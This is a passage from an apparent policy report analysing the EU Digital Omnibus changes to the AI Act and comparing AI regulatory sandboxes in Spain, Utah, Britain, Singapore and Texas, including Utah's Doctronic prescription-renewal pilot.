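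Anjinho found procedural failings that together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had kept poor records of why it made exceptions and had not consulted a balanced range of people on the due-diligence and farming proposals. It had also given its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the due-diligence change, although its fast-track procedure allows 48 hours.

In its reply, the Commission promised to record and explain future exceptions and to publish the evidence for an urgent proposal within three months. That may still be too slow, because legislators adopted the first part of the sustainability package, which postponed some of the duties, 47 days after the Commission proposed it. In the farming case, the evidence came out seven months after the law had passed.

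The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the three cases that June, but Anjinho doubted that the promises would be enough. The Commission's criteria for urgency include the "political context", and she feared that urgent law-making could become the norm in the EU. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *By invitation only*, written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU. They found that the Commission drew up the sustainability package after a few closed meetings in which large companies and American interests had too much weight. They also say that under the Commission's planned new rules a single commissioner could decide which proposals skip consultation.

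The process behind the AI omnibus, which Anjinho did not examine, looks better. Legislators spent almost eight months on it and received several official opinions. They also had a real deadline, since the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. However, the estimate of its benefits is weak, because the €1.2 billion the Commission expects to save each year covers the whole digital package, including data and cybersecurity rules.

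### Changes to the AI Act

The table sorts the main changes in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by how they affect the duties. It leaves out the changes to sandboxes and real-world testing.

| Kind of change | Subject | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed | Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software | Duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 |
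| Postponed | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 |
| Postponed | Marking of AI-generated content | Providers of systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 |
| Narrowed | "Safety component" | The term excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience, unless its failure would endanger people |
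| Narrowed | AI literacy | Organisations must support staff training but need not guarantee any level of skill |
| Lightened | Registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Providers leave out two items |
| Lightened | Paperwork for smaller firms | More firms can use simplified forms and procedures |
| Moved | AI in machinery | Machinery law will contain the requirements |
| Limited | Duties that duplicate other product laws | The Commission may limit them only where protection is equal |
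| Widened | Use of sensitive data to find bias | More organisations may do it, under strict conditions |
| Tightened | Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | A ban has applied since 2 December 2026 |
| Tightened | Enforcement by the Commission's AI Office | The office gains inspections, fines and daily penalties |
| Tightened | Suppliers of systems that others turn into high-risk ones | They must pass on known faults or face fines |

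Legislators state in the preamble that they wanted to help firms comply "without reducing the level of protection". That is plausible for some of the changes in the table, but not for the postponements.

### Why the high-risk duties start later

Legislators mainly attributed the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities. The AI Act's duties are often general. For example, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure accuracy or what level is enough. European standards organisations are supposed to fill in these details. A firm that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply, so it doesn't have to prove compliance another way. Only one of the planned AI standards had been published by October 2026.

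Member states were also late in setting up supervisory authorities for the AI Act and the system for approving certification bodies. The omnibus partly works around these delays by letting bodies that already certify products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for formal approval under the Act by late January 2028.

The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, legislators will have to apply the duties without them or postpone the duties a second time. In the preamble, legislators only urge the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time. Some of it may arrive just three months before the first duties begin, because the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale.

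Standards will also strongly affect how strict the Act is in practice, since most firms will probably follow them and do no more. People outside the industry therefore have reason to care how they are written. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process of developing them more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

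The postponement also covers the rule that defines which systems are high-risk. Other parts of the Act, including the duty to report serious incidents, apply only to high-risk systems, so they are presumably delayed too. Regulators may therefore lose 16 months of reports on how recruitment and credit programs fail, which are one of the few ways they could learn whom to inspect first. A recruitment program that screens 300,000 applicants a year would screen 400,000 during the delay. If the postponed duties would have prevented one wrongful rejection for every hundred applicants, 4,000 more people would be wrongly rejected, and few of them would find out.

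### A hiring tool sold the day before

The start date will also matter for years afterwards, because Article 111(2) gives a grace period to programs already on the market before that date. Suppose a firm makes a program that ranks job applicants and sells its first licence to one employer on 1 December 2027, the day before the high-risk duties begin. The duties will then apply to the program only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, one lawful sale brings the whole type and model into the grace period, so the firm can sell the program to 500 more employers in 2028 and 2029 without meeting the duties. A competitor that makes its first sale on 2 December must meet all of them, even if its program is safer.

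If a program is meant for public authorities, such as a state employment agency, the provider and the agency must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not its design changes. Programs covered by the grace period are still subject to the Act's bans and to data-protection and discrimination law. The original Act already had a grace period, but the omnibus gave firms 16 more months to qualify for it and confirmed that a single sale is enough.

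The rule could make programs less safe by discouraging repairs. If the firm discovered in 2029 that its program ranks older applicants unfairly, retraining it might count as a significant design change, and the firm would then have to meet every high-risk duty at once. Leaving the fault alone would have no consequences under the Act, although the firm might still face a discrimination claim. Panakeia had a similar problem with its cancer program in the AI Airlock.

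The preamble adds to the uncertainty by referring in one place to a design that "remains unchanged" and in another to "any significant change", because many software updates fall between the two. The Act, as annotated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a related term, "substantial modification". But that definition depends on what the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements, and a program sold before the cut-off may never have had one.

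The grace period may not last long for most AI products. A firm that never changed its hiring program would soon fall behind competitors, especially if the program relies on a language model that the supplier keeps replacing. The grace period would matter most for simple scoring programs that work well enough to leave alone. Regulators could reduce the damage by stating that correcting a safety fault or a bias does not end the grace period, as long as the firm reports the correction.

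### Narrower definitions and lighter paperwork

Under the new wording, a program that decides which lift to send to which floor is not a safety component, because it serves efficiency and people wait longer if it fails. A program that detects a person between the closing doors is one, because its purpose is to prevent injury. Providers decide the intended purpose themselves, which could invite the problem that arose with TORTUS, whose note-taking program was in a low risk class because of its stated purpose. To guard against this, legislators also count a program as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, whatever the provider calls it. The definition is sound, and the main risk is that providers will apply it to their own products with nobody checking.

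The duty on AI literacy is now weaker. Since February 2025, providers and organisations that use AI had been required to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators argued that the old duty was a burden, particularly for small firms. It was also vague, so it may not have achieved much. But much of the safety of high-risk AI depends on people noticing when a program is wrong. The trainees in Glasgow agreed with their X-ray program more and more often, which suggests that this cannot be taken for granted. An inspector can check whether a company held a course, but the company no longer has to show that anyone learned from it.

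The omnibus laws simplified registration for some AI systems. A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's high-risk list, for example because the system only does a minor preparatory task. The provider must still enter the system in a public EU database, but no longer has to include a summary of its reasons or a list of the countries where the system is on sale. It must keep its full assessment and give it to national authorities on request. Journalists and researchers have no right to request it, so they lose the easiest way to spot a doubtful self-assessment. The change also saves providers very little, because they still have to write down their reasons.

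Small mid-caps, firms with fewer than 750 employees, can now submit simplified technical documentation, as small and medium-sized enterprises already could. All small and medium-sized enterprises that are not tied to a larger group can now simplify parts of their quality management system, an option previously limited to the very smallest firms. These changes could help compliance if the simplified documentation form still contains what an inspector needs, but the Commission has not yet designed it.

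Small mid-caps also face lower fines. For most violations the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small mid-caps it is now whichever is lower. For a firm with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million. The old maximum could have bankrupted such a firm, so regulators might never have imposed it. But lower fines give smaller companies less reason to be careful, and a program from a company with 700 employees can rank as many job applicants as one from a much larger company.

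### Machinery and duplicate duties

Industrial robots and other machines are moving out of the AI Act's main system. The Act would originally have applied its high-risk requirements directly to AI safety components in machines, alongside the EU's machinery law. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties for other products start. If the Commission meets that date, there should be no gap, and manufacturers will have one set of rules to follow. Evidence on older medical devices also suggests that machinery is a fairly safe place to simplify.

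The list of what the Commission must carry over includes the technical requirements, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. It leaves out the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, such as assigning competent people to oversee them and telling workers about them beforehand. A factory would still have to follow ordinary workplace-safety law, which may cover some of these duties.

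Legislators were more cautious with other products, such as medical devices and toys. The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit one of the AI Act's duties where another product law gives equal or better protection, but only if overall protection does not fall. The Commission must specify the systems, duties and conditions by 2 August 2027, and Parliament or the Council can block its decision.

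Whether this works will depend on how the Commission judges if two laws' requirements are equal. Medical-device law already requires makers to manage risks, so a second risk-management file may add little. But a maker could meet a general duty to manage risks without checking whether its program misses more cancers on dark skin, which was one of DeepX Health's concerns in the Airlock. The Commission should therefore compare the specific tests each law requires, not just whether both have a chapter on risk.

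### New bans, powers and duties

The omnibus also made the AI Act stricter in places. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal in the EU to sell or use AI to make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. For sellers, the ban covers "nudification" apps built for the purpose, as well as general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators' examples of safeguards include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Providers must also respond to misuse that they notice or that others report. Users break the ban only if they use a system for that purpose, so generating such an image by accident is not an offence.

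The Commission's AI Office gained more power over companies. It is now the sole supervisor of AI systems, such as chatbots, that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. There are some exceptions for regulated products and public functions such as policing. The office can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to give access to a system and explain it. It can impose the Act's fines and add a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to cooperate.

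These powers could do a lot for safety, given how well inspections worked in American workplaces, but only if the AI Office uses them. Legislators promised it adequate resources, subject to the EU budget. The drawback of making its powers exclusive is that a national authority that suspects one of these systems of breaking the rules must now ask the office to investigate instead of acting alone. The office has up to four months to reply and may decline if it gives reasons.

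A less prominent change may help when one company builds a product on another's AI system and neither knows enough to make it safe, a problem that affects much of the AI industry. If a firm turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now tell the firm about known limitations and failure modes (the ways the system goes wrong) and give it the technical access it needs for testing. The law thus requires providers to share safety lessons directly with another firm, instead of leaving them to reach it through a sandbox exit report, and regulators can now fine providers who refuse. But a provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and cautious providers will probably do so.

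### Sensitive data and the data-protection authorities

Providers of high-risk AI systems could already process sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin or health, in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. Of the omnibus's changes, this is the closest to the work of the EU's data-protection authorities, which delivered a joint opinion on the draft law on 20 January 2026.

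Supporters of the change argue that a company can rarely tell whether its program treats ethnic groups differently unless it knows people's ethnicity. Critics object on privacy grounds that many more organisations will hold information that could do serious damage if it leaked.

Legislators tried to address both concerns by setting conditions. An organisation must show that synthetic or anonymous data would not work, keep the data away from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias. These conditions seem strict enough on paper, but the organisations that the change adds have no duty to look for bias, so only the careful ones will use the permission.

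### Could firms have complied without standards?

Supporters of the postponement argue that firms cannot meet duties for which no standards exist. A firm that designed its own accuracy tests in 2026 might have had to rebuild them when the standard appeared. National authorities might also have interpreted the same duty in different ways.

Under several product laws, a manufacturer may certify its own product if it follows the relevant standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can still do this only if standards or official specifications also cover all the AI requirements. Otherwise, it would need an outside certification body, and the system for approving those bodies was also late.

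This is a good case for postponing some duties, but not all of them. A firm does not need a European standard to keep logs, write instructions for users, put a named person in charge of oversight or report a serious incident. Legislators could have started those duties on time and delayed the ones on accuracy and robustness. They did something similar for sexual deepfakes, giving providers about four months to put "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in place without any harmonised standard. They evidently believed that companies can work out what a general duty requires when the harm is serious enough.

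Public bodies caused much of the delay, since the Commission requests the standards and national governments set up the authorities. Firms gained time, while the people the Act is meant to protect had to wait longer for that protection. The Commission and the governments then helped to write the postponement. Unless there is some penalty for missing the next deadline, they have little reason to hurry.

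### The proposal on data and privacy law

On the same day as the AI omnibus, the Commission presented a second proposal, to simplify data-protection, privacy and cybersecurity rules. It was still going through the legislative process in mid-November 2026. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Commission (2025) has promised that the digital package will cut costs "without compromising on data protection". The result will matter for AI because data-protection law is among the main protections for someone whom a hiring program rejects before December 2027, and will remain so afterwards for programs in the grace period.

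## The first AI sandboxes and what they recorded

While the EU was rewriting the AI Act, Spain was checking products against the original version and helping firms prepare for rules that had not yet taken effect. By contrast, the American state of Utah set aside rules that had protected patients for decades. Britain, Singapore and Texas have also started AI schemes.

### Spain's rehearsal for the AI Act

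Spain created its sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal (Pinsent Masons' *Spain legislates for first EU AI Act regulatory sandbox* (2023)). A year later, the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service opened the call for high-risk systems (*The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service launches the first call* (2024)). The ministry received 44 applications, and work with participants began in April 2025. Eleven systems had completed the programme when it closed on 12 June 2026 (the ministry's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026)).

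Participants first received training and advice on their duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally went through a check against the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Spain did not need to waive these requirements because they were not due to apply until August 2026.

The main product is a set of guides for other firms. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, published two introductory guides, thirteen technical ones on subjects such as risk management and data governance, and a checklist tool. They are meant to help firms until the official European standards are ready. AESIA shared these guides faster than the ICO shared its lessons on anonymity. Eleven systems also went through a full check without a complete set of standards, which weakens the argument that firms could do nothing until the standards arrived.

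That argument would be weaker if Spain had shown how well the systems did. The ministry's closing announcement has no figures for how many requirements each system failed at first, what the firms changed or what the work cost. According to the announcement, each system received a diploma, which a hospital or employer could easily mistake for a safety certificate, even though the programme that checked the systems had also coached their makers.

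Six weeks after the closing ceremony, the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties the participants had prepared for, which gave competitors that had not prepared at least 16 more months to comply. AESIA had already promised to update its guides once the omnibus passed.

The pilot influenced Spain's AI bill, which the government approved on 26 May 2026. The bill allows more sandboxes and requires authorities responsible for fundamental rights to take part in all of them. These changes could improve later sandboxes, but they do not alter the duties on AI products.

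### Utah's waivers by contract

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, separate from the state's sandbox for legal services. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company to relax a state rule for one product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule must also sign. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice.

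The office signed its first agreement in late 2024 with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. The agreement gave the company mild relief by allowing it time to correct the problem before the state imposed a penalty if the chatbot provided therapy that only a licensed professional may give.

A few months later, Utah passed a law on mental-health chatbots with the office's support. It limits what a chatbot may do with users' personal information and requires it to disclose that it is an AI. This is the most substantial rule change connected with an AI sandbox so far, and it added protection. But the agreement was too recent to have produced much evidence by then, so the law probably drew more on the office's wider research on chatbots than on the test.

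### An AI that renews prescriptions

Utah's best-known agreement is with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The parties signed it in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one.

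Normally, only licensed professionals may prescribe. Utah published its signed contract with Doctronic as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Under the contract, the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise prescription renewals, or against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. The division gave up only its own enforcement, so patients can still sue and privacy law still applies.

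The contract also makes a smaller concession, exempting the AI from Utah's requirement that telehealth providers keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic must log every decision for review, so the evidence should exist, but an injured patient may have to fight to get it.

Federal law still applies, because a state cannot waive it. The FDA oversees software that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think that includes Doctronic's product. The company's executives would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)).

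### Which drugs, and who checks

The original list had about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excluded controlled substances and injections, and the AI cannot change a dose or start a new drug. The list still included some risky medicines, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. The office has since removed butalbital, a potentially addictive sedative found in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them.

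The contract relaxes the doctors' checks in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The second phase is well designed because it lets the AI act alone while doctors still look for every mistake. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10 per cent of cases in that phase. If the plan has changed, Utah will lose the most informative part of the test.

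Sampling is a weak way to find rare errors. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 renewals a month and five are wrong. Checking 50 at random has about a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and checking 100 has about a 41 per cent chance.

The office also tightened the requirement for moving to the second phase. Originally, 250 cases of any kind were enough, so the AI could have qualified on vitamins and cholesterol pills and then renewed blood thinners on its own. Now each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if each class counts as a group, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. But even if a group's 250 prescriptions contain no serious errors, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, by the rule of three.

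### The first five months

Utah released results from the first five months in May 2026, while doctors were still checking every renewal. Fierce Healthcare gives them as percentages, which are easier to follow if applied to 1,000 requests:

| Step | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 698 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
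| AI did not recommend renewal | 280 |
| Doctor agreed with the AI | 193 |
| Doctor thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals that neither doctor accepted, 3 per cent of the AI's recommendations, matter most because in the next phase the AI would send cases like these straight to the pharmacy. Most would probably do no harm, since Doctronic rated the disagreements it had reported by about March as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But at the same rate, 10,000 automatic renewals a year would include about 300 such cases.

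The 97 per cent agreement rate after second opinions is also biased upward, because the second doctors saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so they could only raise the rate. If they had also reviewed the 655 accepted renewals and questioned 5 per cent of them, another 33 would have been in doubt. The fairer figure is 91 per cent. The office told the medical board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*), which is encouraging if both rates were measured the same way.

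The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a kidney problem, they might never have known. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The office later told the board that it had strengthened the requirements on records, and it has also started an independent evaluation of the data.

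Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found some refusals too cautious. This might help patients who need their medicine, but a looser system could also make more mistakes, and the published agreement rates describe the system before any such change. The company earns nothing from safety margins that turn customers away, so the state should require a new test after each significant adjustment.

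Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of to the state, and tell users how to complain to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. In a status update after about three months, the office said neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). This is weak evidence that the AI would be safe acting alone, because doctors were stopping bad renewals before they reached patients. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

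### Security and the medical board

Outside testers who tried to manipulate Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the AI from supplying controlled drugs. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary patients, and a fixed drug list limits what an attacker can obtain, however persuasive they are. But the answer does not cover people who want a drug on the list for a bad reason, and an agreement rate measured on honest patients does not show how the system handles them.

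The strongest opposition came from doctors. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The head of the board told the Associated Press that he had first heard of it on the news. The five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists, and none was a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, partly because doctors were still reviewing every refill.

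The state was right that patients faced little immediate danger, but the board also had a good case, because people who know how renewals go wrong should help design the test. Utah has since set up a working group with the board. Its other changes include outside validation of Doctronic's data and clearer terms on liability, and companies in the sandbox must now self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI. Utah can evidently improve the sandbox as it runs, although it could have learned some of these lessons before the sandbox started.

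### Utah expands and drafts a law

In October 2026 Utah approved three more health pilots. One AI will write initial prescriptions for acne, another will renew prescriptions, and a third will plan pelvic-floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)). All three may eventually work without human review (Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026)). Starting a treatment is harder than continuing one because no doctor has already made the diagnosis, but a mistake with acne cream is easier to correct than one with a heart drug.

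Utah also arranged for outside evaluators, and two large hospital systems agreed to test AI tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026)). That should produce better evidence than Doctronic's doctors can. Still, the main results Utah had published by then came from the phase with full advance review, so the state expanded the programme without knowing how the first AI performed alone. The office had about 40 more proposals waiting when it asked the board to help assess them.

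The office, working with a state legislator, then published a draft law on 24 November. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that under the draft, an AI could act before a clinician reviews its decision only under a sandbox agreement. Checking a sample of decisions would not count as review, nor would checking a decision after it has reached the patient, so the checks in Doctronic's second and third phases would not qualify.

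The draft would also make whoever controls such an AI liable for malpractice as a healthcare provider. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of the parties in control, and no sandbox agreement could waive that liability. That would help when a hospital and a software company blame each other. It also follows the lesson of Rogers's study of medical devices, that removing a check is safer when injured people can sue. But Utah's legislature will not consider the draft until 2027.

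### Tests in Britain and Singapore

The FCA began AI Live Testing in October 2025 for firms that want to use AI with real customers or in live business. It planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each (FCA (2025)). The first included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and covered uses such as financial advice and help with debt. The second started in April 2026 and covers uses such as credit-score insights and payments by AI agents (Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (2026)). The FCA supervises and advises the firms with help from Advai, a company that tests AI.

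These participants are a better source of lessons than the start-ups in the FCA's original sandbox in one respect, because a large bank has enough customers to reveal fairly rare failures and enough complaints staff to record them. Whether the public learns of them depends on the FCA, which promised a report on good and poor practice for late 2026 and an evaluation in early 2027. The evaluation would be much more useful if it compared complaints about the AI services with complaints about the services they replace.

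Singapore focuses on testing methods. In early 2025 the government-backed AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. In May it published the lessons, and in July it turned the pilot into a permanent Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Singapore has no general AI law to waive, and the scheme is meant to make independent testing more common.

The testers learned that standard benchmarks often missed the risks of a particular product, and that organisations seldom had suitable test data ready. Checking only a system's final answer could miss faults in the steps before it. Language models were useful as judges, but people had to check their scores, as Philips also found in the AI Airlock. These lessons can help firms anywhere, and Singapore drew on them for voluntary guidance on testing. But the pilot did not follow the systems' users, so it recorded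 failures in the systems but not whether they harmed anyone.

Britain's proposed AI Growth Lab would go further than AI Live Testing, since it could suspend rules. When the government asked for views on the lab in October 2025, it was considering whether one central body or the individual regulators should run it, and whether to put some rules off limits, such as those protecting human rights and workers. The lab depends on the planned Regulating for Growth Bill, so it has run no tests yet. Who runs it will matter for safety, because a central body can settle conflicts between regulators but may also be more interested in growth than the regulator whose rule it wants to suspend.

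### Texas and the federal proposal

Texas adopted a general AI law in 2025 that took effect on 1 January 2026. Its sandbox lets a company test an AI system for up to 36 months without some of the licences or permissions that state law would otherwise require. During the test, the state cannot punish the company for breaking a waived rule. The law's own bans, including those on AI built to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, still apply.

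Companies must report every three months on their system's performance, how they are reducing its risks, and feedback from consumers and others affected. The department running the scheme reports to the legislature each year and can recommend changes to the law. These duties are sensible, but "feedback" is a looser term than Utah's complaints and adverse health outcomes, and a company could report it selectively. Three years is also a long time for a test, and a product on the market under a waiver for that long looks more like an ordinary product with fewer rules.

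At the federal level, Senator Ted Cruz proposed the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let a company ask the White House's science and technology office to waive or modify a federal rule that obstructs its AI product. The agency responsible for the rule would assess the request, and the company could appeal to the White House office if the agency refused. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it until it had lasted ten years in total. Companies would have to explain the risks beforehand and report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

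Supporters argue that many federal rules assume a human will do the work, and so block useful products for reasons unrelated to safety. They also say that waivers would show Congress which rules are outdated and help American companies compete with China. The first point is sound, and Doctronic is a good example. The bill's 72-hour reporting deadline is also stricter than Utah's monthly reporting requirement.

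Consumer groups say the bill would let companies experiment on the public and escape the rules written to protect it. Critics also object to the White House's power to overrule specialist agencies, which seems the more serious flaw. An agency such as the FDA might refuse a waiver because it knows how a type of product injures people, while a political office would have reasons to side with a favoured company. Ten years is also far longer than anyone needs to learn whether a rule is necessary. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, a senator will have to reintroduce it.

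### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Rules waived? | Harm counted? | Results published? | Rule changed as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's pilot | No | No figures | Guides, but no scores for systems | Provisions on sandboxes in a bill |
| Utah, ElizaChat | Partly: time to correct breaches | No figures | Little | Chatbot law in 2025, probably based mostly on wider research |
| Utah, Doctronic | Yes | Yes, from reports by the company and the public | Five months of agreement rates | Draft law for 2027 |
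| FCA AI Live Testing | None announced | To be seen | Evaluation due in early 2027 | Not yet |
| Singapore | No | No, only failures in tests | Lessons from 17 pairings | Voluntary guidance |
| Texas | Yes | Partly, through companies' reports | Annual reports to the legislature | Not yet |
| AI Growth Lab | Proposed | Undecided | Not started | Not started |
| SANDBOX Act | Proposed | Would require incident reports | Not started | Not started |

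The schemes that waive rules collect more information about harm than those that only advise, probably because their regulators bear more responsibility for any harm. That is some reason to prefer a waiver with strict reporting to informal leniency without it. But none of the schemes in the table has compared its users with similar people outside it, so even Utah's figures cannot show whether an AI renewal is safer than an ordinary one. Utah could make that comparison fairly cheaply by using insurance claims to check how often patients went to hospital in the three months after a Doctronic renewal, and how often patients on the same drug did so after a renewal by their own doctor.

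All this evidence is very recent. Doctronic's service has been open for less than a year, and Texas's law has been in force for about as long. Spain's participants will not have to meet the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet check whether the training improved their compliance. Utah's other sandbox, for legal services, ran for more than two years before the court first narrowed it. Doctronic must report all harm, lawsuits and complaints within 30 days of its agreement ending, but in December 2026, after the pilot's first 12 months were over, Nonalgorithmic still described it as running. Each extension would delay that report.

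## Applying the AI Act and the choices still open

The national AI sandboxes that the EU requires will work more like Spain's than Utah's, because the AI Act does not release participants from its duties. Article 57 covers the sandboxes, and Article 58 requires the Commission to write more detailed rules for them. Article 59 covers the reuse of personal data, and Articles 60 and 60a cover tests on real users outside a sandbox. The basic framework is fairly settled, but the Commission and national authorities still have to make most of the choices that will determine how much anyone learns about safety.

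### From application to exit report

A start-up developing a program that ranks job applicants would first apply to a national authority for a place in a sandbox. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules, would admit systems that are not yet on sale or that their makers intend to modify substantially. The authority would consider whether the firm needs the sandbox, how much regulators could learn, and whether the project is useful to the public, economically viable and new. It would have to reply within three months, and rejected firms could appeal. Small and medium-sized firms would get priority and pay nothing unless their project caused exceptional costs.

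The firm and the authority then agree on a plan. Under the draft, the plan sets an end date and objectives, lists the legal requirements the project covers, and records whether the system uses personal data. Since the omnibus, it must also include details of any test on real people.

During the project, the authority gives guidance on identifying risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and on whether the firm's safeguards work (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). If the system uses personal data, the data-protection authority must take part. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the project serves a major public interest and anonymous data would not be enough. Participants must keep the data in an isolated environment, delete it afterwards and not use it to make decisions about the people concerned. Norway's welfare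 agency had no clear permission for this kind of reuse when it wanted to train a model on old sick-leave records.

At the end of a firm's time in the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The firm can show the report to inspectors and certification bodies, which must take it "positively into account" and speed up their checks to a reasonable extent. Under the draft rules, leaving a sandbox does not amount to approval. An employer buying the program may mistake the report for approval, so authorities should probably print that warning on the first page of every report.

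### Fines, liability and when the authority steps in

Authorities may not fine a sandbox participant under the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The same applies to other laws, such as data-protection law, if the authority responsible for them helped to supervise the project and gave guidance. For now, the protection under other laws probably matters more, because the AI Act's main high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, whereas data-protection fines can already reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

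This protection is firmer than the ICO's comfort from enforcement because it is part of the law. It does not waive the firm's duties, and the authority can still order the firm to correct a breach. The promise on fines mentions only "prospective providers", while the sentence on liability covers existing providers too. A company that already sells a system and brings a modified version into the sandbox may therefore not be protected from fines.

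Participants remain liable for any damage they cause to others, which is sensible given Rogers's results. But Article 57 does not require them to carry insurance, even though the start-ups that get priority are the firms least able to pay damages. Utah's AI sandbox now requires insurance, and EU authorities could add the same condition to their terms.

If a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears, it must be adequately reduced. If that is impossible, the authority can suspend the test or end the firm's participation, and it must notify the AI Office of its decision. These notices could be useful evidence of how often authorities stop tests for safety reasons. However, Article 57 also directs authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI". This adds to the risk of cheerleading that Allen describes, and it will not help an official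 deciding whether to stop a promising project.

### Tests outside a sandbox

A firm can also test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox. This option was limited to high-risk uses such as recruitment until the omnibus extended it to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for products whose own laws will incorporate the AI Act's requirements. These include cars, aircraft, trains and now machinery.

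| | Sandbox (Article 57) | Own test (Article 60) | Own test (Article 60a) |
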